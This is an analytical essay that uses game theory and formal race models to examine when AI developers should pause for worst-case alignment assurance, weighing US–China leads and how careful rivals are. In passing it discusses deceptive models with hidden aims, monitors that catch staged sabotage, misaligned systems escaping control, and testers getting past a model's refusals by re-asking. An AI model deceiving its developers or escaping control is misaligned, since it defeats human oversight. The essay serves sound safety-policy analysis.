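It is stable for both developers to wait and also for both to race, and which happens depends on how much they trust each other to wait. If the developer thinks the rival will wait with probability *p*, and we treat the scores as amounts, waiting is better when 4*p* + (1 − *p*) is greater than 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* above one half. If waiting alone had a payoff of −2 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed 0.8. A unilateral threshold works well in this game if the rival believes the developer will keep to it, because the rival then gets 4 by waiting and only 3 by racing.

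In deadlock, at least one developer would rather everyone race than everyone wait. Here the careful developer has the same preferences as in the stag hunt, but the rival does not.

| Deadlock | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

The rival races in either case, and it would refuse a joint pause because its payoff is 3 when both race and 2 when both wait. A unilateral threshold gives the rival its best outcome. It would accept even a common threshold only with an added incentive, such as a penalty or a payment.

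In all three tables, waiting alone is the careful developer's worst outcome, but that ranking is open to dispute. In the earlier break-even calculation, a developer that cared about the total risk sometimes did better by waiting, even when certain to lose the lead. A developer with those preferences should wait whichever game its rival is playing.

### Which game the developers are in

Axios calls the American labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Karnofsky strongly disagrees. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He does not name the companies, and he allows that this could change.

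Karnofsky's observation rules out a stag hunt with those companies, but not a prisoner's dilemma, where a player also takes advantage of a rival that waits. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if they would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and deadlock if they would prefer the joint race. Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, which suggests he has something like deadlock in mind, but he offers no evidence on how those companies would respond to a joint pause.

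At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so". In the same exchange, Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. These statements are weak evidence, since no one was offering a joint pause. If they are sincere, the three companies are not in deadlock with one another, but they could be in either of the other two games.

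It matters which one, because the remedies differ. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies can escape a race by changing it into a game where cooperation is rational. They identify five things that help:

- more confidence that the other side will cooperate;
- a larger gain from cooperating together;
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone;
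- a smaller gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates;
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

More confidence that the rival will wait is enough to solve a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma above, because racing is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. The payoffs have to change there. If a fine or lost customers cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, a developer that expects its rival to wait would wait too, and the game would become a stag hunt. Deadlock needs a larger change in payoffs. Askell and colleagues note that if joint restraint is worth more in total but one party would lose by it, those who gain may still be able to strike a bargain by compensating the one who loses.

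Karnofsky's claim is therefore compatible with that of Askell and colleagues, since he describes the payoffs that some firms face now and they describe how to change those payoffs. They point out that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early but generally do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive. The comparison is less encouraging for misalignment because, as they also observe, liability does little against a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not be able to enforce a judgment.

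### How shared danger changes the game

A misaligned system could harm its developer as well as everyone else. A company that skimps on alignment assurance therefore risks its own future more than a company that skimps on, say, privacy.

Let *d* be the loss a rival expects from catastrophe if anyone races, which is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by how bad the rival thinks it would be. If we subtract *d* from the rival's payoff in every outcome of the deadlock table where somebody races, the rival's payoffs match each of the three games in turn as *d* grows.

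| Rival's expected loss (*d*) | Rival races alone | Both race | Both wait | Rival waits alone | Rival's preferences match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Deadlock |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | Stag hunt |

When *d* exceeds 1, the rival prefers a joint pause to a joint race. When *d* exceeds 2, it also prefers to wait if the other developer waits. It still races if the other developer races, because in this example one racer creates as much danger as two. If a second racer added enough danger, the rival would wait in that case too.

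The rival acts on its own estimate of *d*, which for alignment can be far from the careful developer's. A rival that trusts typical-case evidence may see a clean test record and put *d* close to zero, while a developer that worries about deception sees a similar record and puts it much higher. This makes a unilateral threshold harder to sustain before anyone has demonstrated danger, because more rivals are likely to put *d* low and race ahead while the careful developer waits. Later, when the danger is plainer, the same rivals may be in a stag hunt and respond to a pause by pausing too.

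### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model. In it, *n* teams race to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be powerful enough that coming first matters a great deal. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

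The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams choose safety levels that form a Nash equilibrium, so no team could do better by changing only its own level.

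Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To win, the follower has to make up the whole of Δ by cutting precautions, so it must choose a level just below *s* − Δ. It has no reason to go lower, because that would only add risk. Winning in this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower therefore holds back as long as

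*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the highest safety level the leader can sustain as Δ/*e*, capped at 1, which is complete safety. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.3 at enmity 1 and 0.6 at enmity 0.5. If enmity is 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe and still win.

The model trades safety against capability one for one, so both can be measured in time. Suppose full worst-case assurance takes ten months and the leader is three months ahead, so Δ is 0.3. The leader can spend three months on assurance if enmity is 1, and six months, twice its lead, if enmity is 0.5. In the second case the follower could overtake the leader, but only with a system so unsafe that winning would be no better for the follower than losing. The second premise of the argument against an early threshold was that the delay is longer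 than the lead. In this model, such a delay isn't enough to lose the race unless enmity is at its maximum.

A unilateral standard survives only up to Δ/*e*, in the sense that the leader can keep to it and still win. But the same arithmetic also shows what happens if the leader commits itself to a stricter standard and loses, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. The follower wins with a safety level just below the leader's standard minus Δ. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

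| Leader's fixed standard | Enmity 1: winner and chance of disaster | Enmity 0.5: winner and chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Leader, 70% | Leader, 70% |
| 0.5 | Follower, 80% | Leader, 50% |
| 0.6 | Follower, 70% | Leader, 40% |
| 0.8 | Follower, 50% | Follower, 50% |
| 1 | Follower, 30% | Follower, 30% |

A standard slightly above the sustainable level is the worst choice. At enmity 1, raising the standard from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the leader lose the race and increases the danger. But if the leader insists on complete safety, a disaster is less likely than under any standard it could win with, because the leader moves so slowly that the follower can take a lot of care and still come first. The leader does worse this way, so a selfish leader wouldn't insist on complete safety, but one that cared only about avoiding disaster would.

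This result is fragile because it requires the follower to fear disaster as much as the leader does and to be equally good at using time to improve safety. A follower that sees no need for worst-case assurance would not use the extra time for it. The argument about ceding the frontier therefore depends heavily on the claim that rivals are less careful, which *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out by giving every team the same attitude to disaster.

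### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking, and in every version of the model it makes disaster less likely. They compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

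| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster. Adding teams usually increases it, partly because the leader is then likely to have a close rival. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

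To the researchers' surprise, ignorance is always the safest case, because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to cut its precautions. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on enmity and on *μ*. This is a problem for alignment assurance, because publishing capability tests makes a developer's evidence more credible but also lets its rivals see how close they are.

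A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Here too, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it to speed and makes the AI more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value. Each firm would prefer that none of them reached it, but could not prevent that by stopping alone.

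### When catastrophe is worse than losing

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster can never be worse for a team than its worst enemy succeeding. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. In its model, two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Winning safely has a payoff of 1 and losing control has a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be much greater than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, whereas a state that pauses and still wins faces no such risk.

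Suppose the winner takes everything and the two states are evenly matched. In the version of the model with little uncertainty about the technology, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Both values fall when there is more uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Doubling the uncertainty lowers 8.9 to about 2.2, because a state is less confident that racing will win.

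When one state is ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Karnofsky fears a similar situation, but here pausing is the leader's better choice. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides behave alike, and *C* is 2. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to 62 per cent. But the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to under 6 per cent, because only the laggard's system is dangerous and the laggard will probably lose. The leader prefers this to racing, even though it cares only about its own interests. A unilateral threshold can therefore be rational even against a rival that will certainly exploit it, provided the leader is far enough ahead and fears catastrophe enough.

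The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 15 per cent figure is a rough reading of expert surveys, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The qualitative result, that a player may prefer to risk defeat once catastrophe can be worse than defeat, is less sensitive to the numbers chosen.

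### When developers can respond to each other

In both these models each player chooses once, but real developers can watch a rival and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, at a slower speed *g*. Firms can race at top speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety does. If either firm goes beyond the safe level, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

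A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate *α* and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever the leading system exceeds the safe level. Two comparisons then determine the outcome.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When *λ* is below this value, both firms prefer the race, a situation called deadlock, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing permanently. If one firm races and its rival's path stays the same, the firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)*α*. When *λ* is above this second value, constant racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down temporarily even if its rival never did. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two critical values are 0.5 and 1.

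Between these values, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma if neither could react to the other. But each knows that its rival will speed up if it does, and this threat can keep both pacing. Both firms pacing and both firms racing are then stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt. If the leader slows down alone, a rival that responds in kind will catch up and then pace too, but if the rival always races, the leader only gives up its lead. In one example from this range, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing immediately and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing.

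Fudenberg and Koh differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new systems until they deploy them. A firm that secretly races for time *L* gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. If *g* is one half and the delay before deployment is six months, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. Openness helps in this model because a firm can respond to what it sees, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* the teams choose once and can use the information only to judge how much risk to take. The newer model seems closer to reality for developers that observe each other over years. Neither result applies to all information, however, because knowing that a rival has stopped is different from knowing that it is only a few weeks behind.

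In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can't restart once they stop, and find that faster news of a rival's decision can also do harm. A firm that will learn of the decision quickly may wait for its rival to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster monitoring can therefore undermine an early stop, although monitoring that is fast enough makes it stable again. If trust is very low, because each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster.

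That model is also the only one of these that bears directly on whether to set the threshold early or late. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the leading system will end up between two capability levels. The lower is where a monopolist would stop, because the risk from going further starts to outweigh the extra profit. The upper is where a firm would stop even if its equally capable rival went no further. A firm that alone adopts a threshold below the lower level does not restrain its rival, which carries on at least to that level. If the firm sets its threshold at the upper level, the rival stops too. The upper level may still be much too late for everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits and not the harm to the public.

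### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments also face elections, which can favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A company has investors, staff and a board who may disagree about whether to wait.

Some of the models also end when one side wins. In *Racing to the Precipice* and the model by Roussel and colleagues, nobody else builds a dangerous system after that, which makes winning look safer than it is. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also restrict their analysis to cases where the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, because in many markets later entrants have done better.

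The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh also leave out the main benefit claimed for a careful leader, that it can use its position to reduce the risk from its rival. They therefore can't settle whether keeping the lead is better for the world. Including that benefit would make giving up the lead look worse than it does in their calculations.

Race models also tend to assume a rate of progress in safety research instead of deriving it from developers' choices. Fudenberg and Koh fix the rate, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives both players the same fixed rate of learning about safety. In reality developers decide how much to spend on safety research, and the race itself may affect what they learn. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if developers replace their systems twice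 as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work, and so make less progress by the time each new level of capability arrives. Fudenberg and Koh report that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe have studied a race in which waiting allows further learning, which is closer to the purpose of a delay for assurance.

For alignment, the largest gap in these models concerns what developers know. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its chance of disaster directly, and everyone agrees on what that number means. In practice, a developer may spend a year seeking worst-case assurance and still not know whether its system is safe, while a rival may spend a month on ordinary tests and sincerely believe it has reached the same level of safety. The careful developer would then think the two were in a stag hunt, while its rival would see no danger that justified waiting.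 As a result, the careful developer could badly misjudge how the rival would respond to a threshold.

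## What is believed about rivals and how each belief moves the threshold

Whether a developer can reasonably wait depends on how far behind its rivals are, how careful they are, whether they would slow down too, and how bad it would be if they took the lead. Researchers have measured the distance between rivals fairly well. There is much less evidence on the other questions, and a developer can easily settle on answers that suit it.

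### How long the lead is

Most measurements compare American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The two comparisons overlap because most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* explains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, it reported that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January.

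A model's measured lag behind the frontier depends on the test. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broad set of benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model only on cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that on short tasks the model did about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. The best open-weight model in those tests, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and warns against applying this estimate to other capabilities.

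The lag may have grown since then. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber for the newer GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a late November estimate that the overall gap could reach nine months, as the US restricts chip rentals to Chinese companies and American developers make their models harder to copy.

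Amodei's estimates also cover American rivals. By his figures, an American company that keeps a threshold alone has a few months to meet it, but if the threshold bound all American companies, they could use their lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

These measurements give the time since the frontier was at the rival's current level, but the lead is the time the rival would need to reach the frontier's current level. The two are equal only if the rival keeps following at the same distance. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning to slow down should ask what the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

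The answer depends on how much of the follower's progress relies on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from a calculation by the think tank IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that. IFP attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model.

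Followers have other advantages. ChinaTalk mentions training data that costs far less a few months after release, stolen secrets, and research ideas that spread through blogs and parties. It concludes that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, though he puts the current gap at three to six months.

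If these estimates are roughly right, a developer's lead depends partly on whether it has released its system. A follower can copy a public system but has to match an unreleased one mostly on its own. However, if Anthropic alone held back its models, Chinese developers could still copy those of OpenAI and Google, so the longer lead is available only if all the leading American companies hold back.

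A long lead favours setting the threshold early because the developer can wait at several capability levels without falling behind. A lead of only a few months can cover the short delays expected while the developer can still show that its system is incapable of serious harm, but perhaps not the longer delays after that. The developer then has to decide whether to use its lead on the early delays or keep it for the later ones.

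### When to spend a lead

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that never waits. The developer will reach three capability levels, where worst-case assurance takes two, four and nine months. With an early threshold, it uses up its lead at levels 1 and 2, and if it then waits the full nine months at level 3, it ends up nine months behind. With a late threshold, it stops only at level 3, where it still has its six-month lead, so the same wait leaves it three months behind.

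A six-month lead is too short for a nine-month task, whether the developer uses the lead now or saves it for later. If the developer resumes development as soon as the lead is gone, whether it should have saved the lead depends on how useful six months of work on the task would be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe without worst-case assurance is 0.5 per cent at level 1, 2 per cent at level 2 and 10 per cent at level 3, and that full assurance removes four fifths of the risk at each level. The early threshold removes 2 percentage points in total, 0.4 at level 1 and 1.6 at level 2. If the benefit of assurance work grows steadily with the time spent on it, the late threshold removes two thirds of the 8 points that full assurance would remove at level 3, or about 5.3. But if the work is useless until it is complete, the late threshold removes nothing and the early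 one is better.

Some kinds of assurance work are useful before they are complete. Each sensitive system that engineers close off to an agent reduces the harm the agent could do, and a monitor that catches 80 per cent of staged sabotage is better than one that catches 50 per cent. But research into whether a model has hidden aims may give no usable answer until it is nearly finished. Saving the lead for level 3 therefore makes more sense for a developer that plans to rely on restrictions and monitoring than for one that hopes to prove its model trustworthy.

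Early work may also shorten later delays. If assurance work at levels 1 and 2 saves *x* months at level 3, the early threshold causes a total delay of 15 − *x* months, compared with nine for the late one. The early threshold therefore uses up no more of the lead only if *x* is at least 6, which means each month of early waiting has to save a month later. That is a lot to expect. Engineers can reuse monitoring software and sabotage tests, but once the system becomes capable of harm, they can no longer use an argument that it is incapable.

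The developer can also start the nine-month task before it reaches level 3, while development continues. If it has done four months' worth by then, the remaining five fit within a six-month lead. Starting the research early may therefore matter more than setting the threshold early. But some of the research may be impossible until the more capable system exists, and a company with a distant threshold may put the work off.

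Saving a lead is also risky because a rival may close the gap anyway. If the lead shrinks from six months to three before level 3, the late developer has gone without worst-case assurance at two levels in return for a three-month lead at the third. A lead that comes from more computing power may grow back after a delay. If it recovers by two months between levels, to a maximum of six, the early developer reaches level 3 with a four-month lead. The early threshold has then shortened its lead at level 3 by two months instead of six.

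Waiting also uses up less of the lead if it slows the rival down. Suppose each month of waiting sets the rival back by a fraction *f* of a month because the rival has less to copy. A delay of *m* months then uses up *m*(1 − *f*) months of lead. A six-month lead is enough for the nine-month delay if *f* is at least one third, and for all 15 months if *f* is at least 0.6. ChinaTalk suggests that *f* could be close to 1 against Chinese developers if all the American labs held back new releases. It predicts that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would reduce the US lead, but probably not eliminate it. Against an American rival that does its own frontier research, *f* is probably much lower.

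How much of its lead a developer loses by delaying also depends on which activity it delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. If Lifland's model is about right, the delay uses up very little of Anthropic's lead but also gives safety researchers very little extra time before dangerous systems arrive.

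In February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei proposed using export controls to keep the US two years ahead of China and spending part of that time on safeguards. A two-year lead would cover all three delays in the example with nine months to spare, but his latest estimate of the lead, 6 to 12 months, would not cover them all.

### How careful rivals are

The best evidence of how careful rivals are concerns misuse. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and found that it helped with cyberattacks without refusing. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. Amodei said in 2025 that an earlier DeepSeek model was the worst his company had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. AISI points out that once a developer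 publishes a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it.

These findings are not about alignment. A company may leave out refusals because customers dislike them and still want a model that pursues only the aims its developer intended, while a company with strict refusals could be careless about hidden aims. China's national AI safety governance framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk, but that doesn't show what a Chinese company would do if it could not rule out that its model was deceptive.

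ChinaTalk does give one reason to expect less patience from Chinese labs. It cites evidence that they tend to rush out their models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones in-house for months. A developer that releases a model as soon as it is built can't test it much first, although a delay doesn't by itself provide assurance.

The record of the American companies is mixed. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI released Astra without a clear verdict from its testers but has since agreed to admit independent evaluators. Anthropic still relies largely on typical-case evidence. One of these two companies may be more careful than the other, but it is hard to show that the difference is large.

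The argument about ceding the frontier works only if a rival is both close behind and careless. The rivals within a few months of Anthropic are mostly American, while the clearest evidence of weak safeguards concerns Chinese developers, who are further behind. A critic of early thresholds therefore can't combine the short lead over OpenAI with DeepSeek's record on safeguards to support this argument.

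Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that worst-case assurance cuts the developer's own risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, that the developer's lead would halve the rival's risk, and that waiting for assurance is certain to lose that lead. Proceeding without assurance then gives a lower total risk only if the rival's system has more than about a 7.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival's risk is 5 per cent, the same as the developer's without assurance, the total is 7.4 per cent when the developer proceeds and 6 per cent when it waits.

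A developer acting alone has more reason to set the threshold late if it believes its rivals are careless, unless leading would do nothing to make their systems safer. If it believes they are about as careful as it is, it has more reason to set the threshold early. Careless rivals also strengthen the case for a common threshold, including an early one, because they most need to be bound by it.

### Whether rivals would slow down too

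Rivals might slow down because they choose to or because they depend on the leader. Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. According to UA.News, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay in November. A company gives up much less by making such statements than by delaying, and Anthropic's delay is too recent for anyone to know whether the others will match it.

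Governments responded less favourably. Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and exclude it from global governance. Amodei himself said in 2025 that China had shown little interest in American safety initiatives. Xataka reports that he thought the arguments for danger were serious enough to worry him but not serious enough to make two competing superpowers stop.

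Rivals that see little danger at first may be willing to wait once the danger is plain, as in the race models. A developer that believes this about its rivals has reason to set the threshold late, but it may then reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has the evidence that would persuade them.

The Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If American developers slowed down together, the Chinese developers who depend on them would have fewer new models to copy, regardless of their goodwill or their views on alignment. This favours setting the threshold early, because the effect can begin before anyone has demonstrated danger.

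It is uncertain how long that dependence will last. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says its new defences have cut the data these companies obtain by 90 to 99 per cent, but may not work for long. Some Chinese researchers also doubt that relying on distillation is wise. A company that loses access to American models has more reason to develop its own methods, and once it has them, an American slowdown will affect it less. Protecting the lead today could therefore make followers less likely to slow down later.

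### How much worse a rival state's lead would be

If OpenAI overtook Anthropic, the most capable developer would still be American and subject to American law. Many people consider a Chinese lead a different kind of loss. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warns that deciding not to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he imagines a data centre with the abilities of ten million people, each a Nobel-level expert in any field. A country that had one would gain economically, scientifically, and in intelligence and defence, for example by controlling swarms of drones.

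Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter in a conflict. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is not obvious that the US would still control it.

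Bauschard's last question matters most for alignment assurance. A developer's nationality matters if its system does what it is told, but very little if the system has harmful aims of its own and escapes control. Someone who fears a Chinese lead should therefore want American systems to be aligned, because a misaligned system would not protect the US from China.

Let *e* be how bad it would be for the rival state to lead, as a fraction of how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose that waiting for worst-case assurance cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and that both sides are equally careful. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as it adds less than 4/*e* percentage points to the chance that the rival state leads. That limit is 4 points if *e* is 1, 8 points if *e* is 0.5, and 40 points if *e* is 0.1.

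A high *e* favours short delays, and therefore a late threshold when the lead is short. But it also matters when the rival takes the lead. A country that falls behind at a low capability level may have time to recover, while one that falls behind just as AI becomes decisive for military power may not. A late threshold puts the whole delay in that later period. Someone with a high *e* might therefore accept an early threshold if the lead is likely to grow back, and should especially want to finish as much assurance work as possible before the decisive stage.

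### How the beliefs combine

Anthropic's leaders believe that their lead is short and that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, but also that careful developers can make the risks of AI very small. They therefore favor short delays for Anthropic alone and longer ones for the whole American industry. Amodei has proposed that American companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. He would also set a common threshold within the United States by stopping companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had kept up.

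In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible so that democracies can slow down more.

The AI Futures Project agrees that the lead is short but thinks alignment will take much longer. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, the choice between spending the lead early and saving it matters much less, because the lead is far too short to cover the delay either way.

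His group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. For now, the group would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than have rules that block a model until its safety has caught up. Lifland thinks such rules can't avoid contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment.

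Going "as slowly as possible without losing" means using up almost the whole lead, which requires an accurate estimate of it. Since 2023 the gap between American and Chinese models has varied between 4 and 14 months, with an average of 7. A country that planned to use up 7 months could end up 3 months behind if the gap were only 4. It would need to watch its rival closely and leave some margin for error.

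Others hold that the US has to stay ahead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties and unilateral restraint both fail. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and says that American protection of allies has done more than the treaty to stop others. It also says that the US needs the best AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software, because cyberattacks are already common.

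This is a reasonable argument for not giving up AI that works as a defence. It is a much weaker argument against worst-case assurance, because an AI that its defender can't rely on may become another attacker. The position also gives no obvious point at which a country could slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could do so, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would mean that no lead is ever large enough to allow time for assurance.

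ChinaTalk and Mowshowitz both argue the opposite from similar facts. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, and Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The two sides differ mostly over how long assurance takes and how bad a Chinese lead would be, so better measurements of the US lead would settle only part of the disagreement.

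### How people misjudge their rivals

Countries have raced against rivals that were much further behind than they feared. In 1939 physicists warned the American government that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and this fear helped launch the Manhattan Project. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Allied investigators found evidence in late 1944 that the Germans had achieved little, but work on the American bomb continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because of the German threat, left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

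Something similar happened with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The US nevertheless deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

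People also underestimate rivals, so a feared rival isn't always far behind. In September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union had already tested one in August. The German and Soviet missile cases show that better information may not stop a race once a government has built a large programme around it. A developer that sets its threshold late because it fears a rival should decide in advance what evidence would make it move the threshold.

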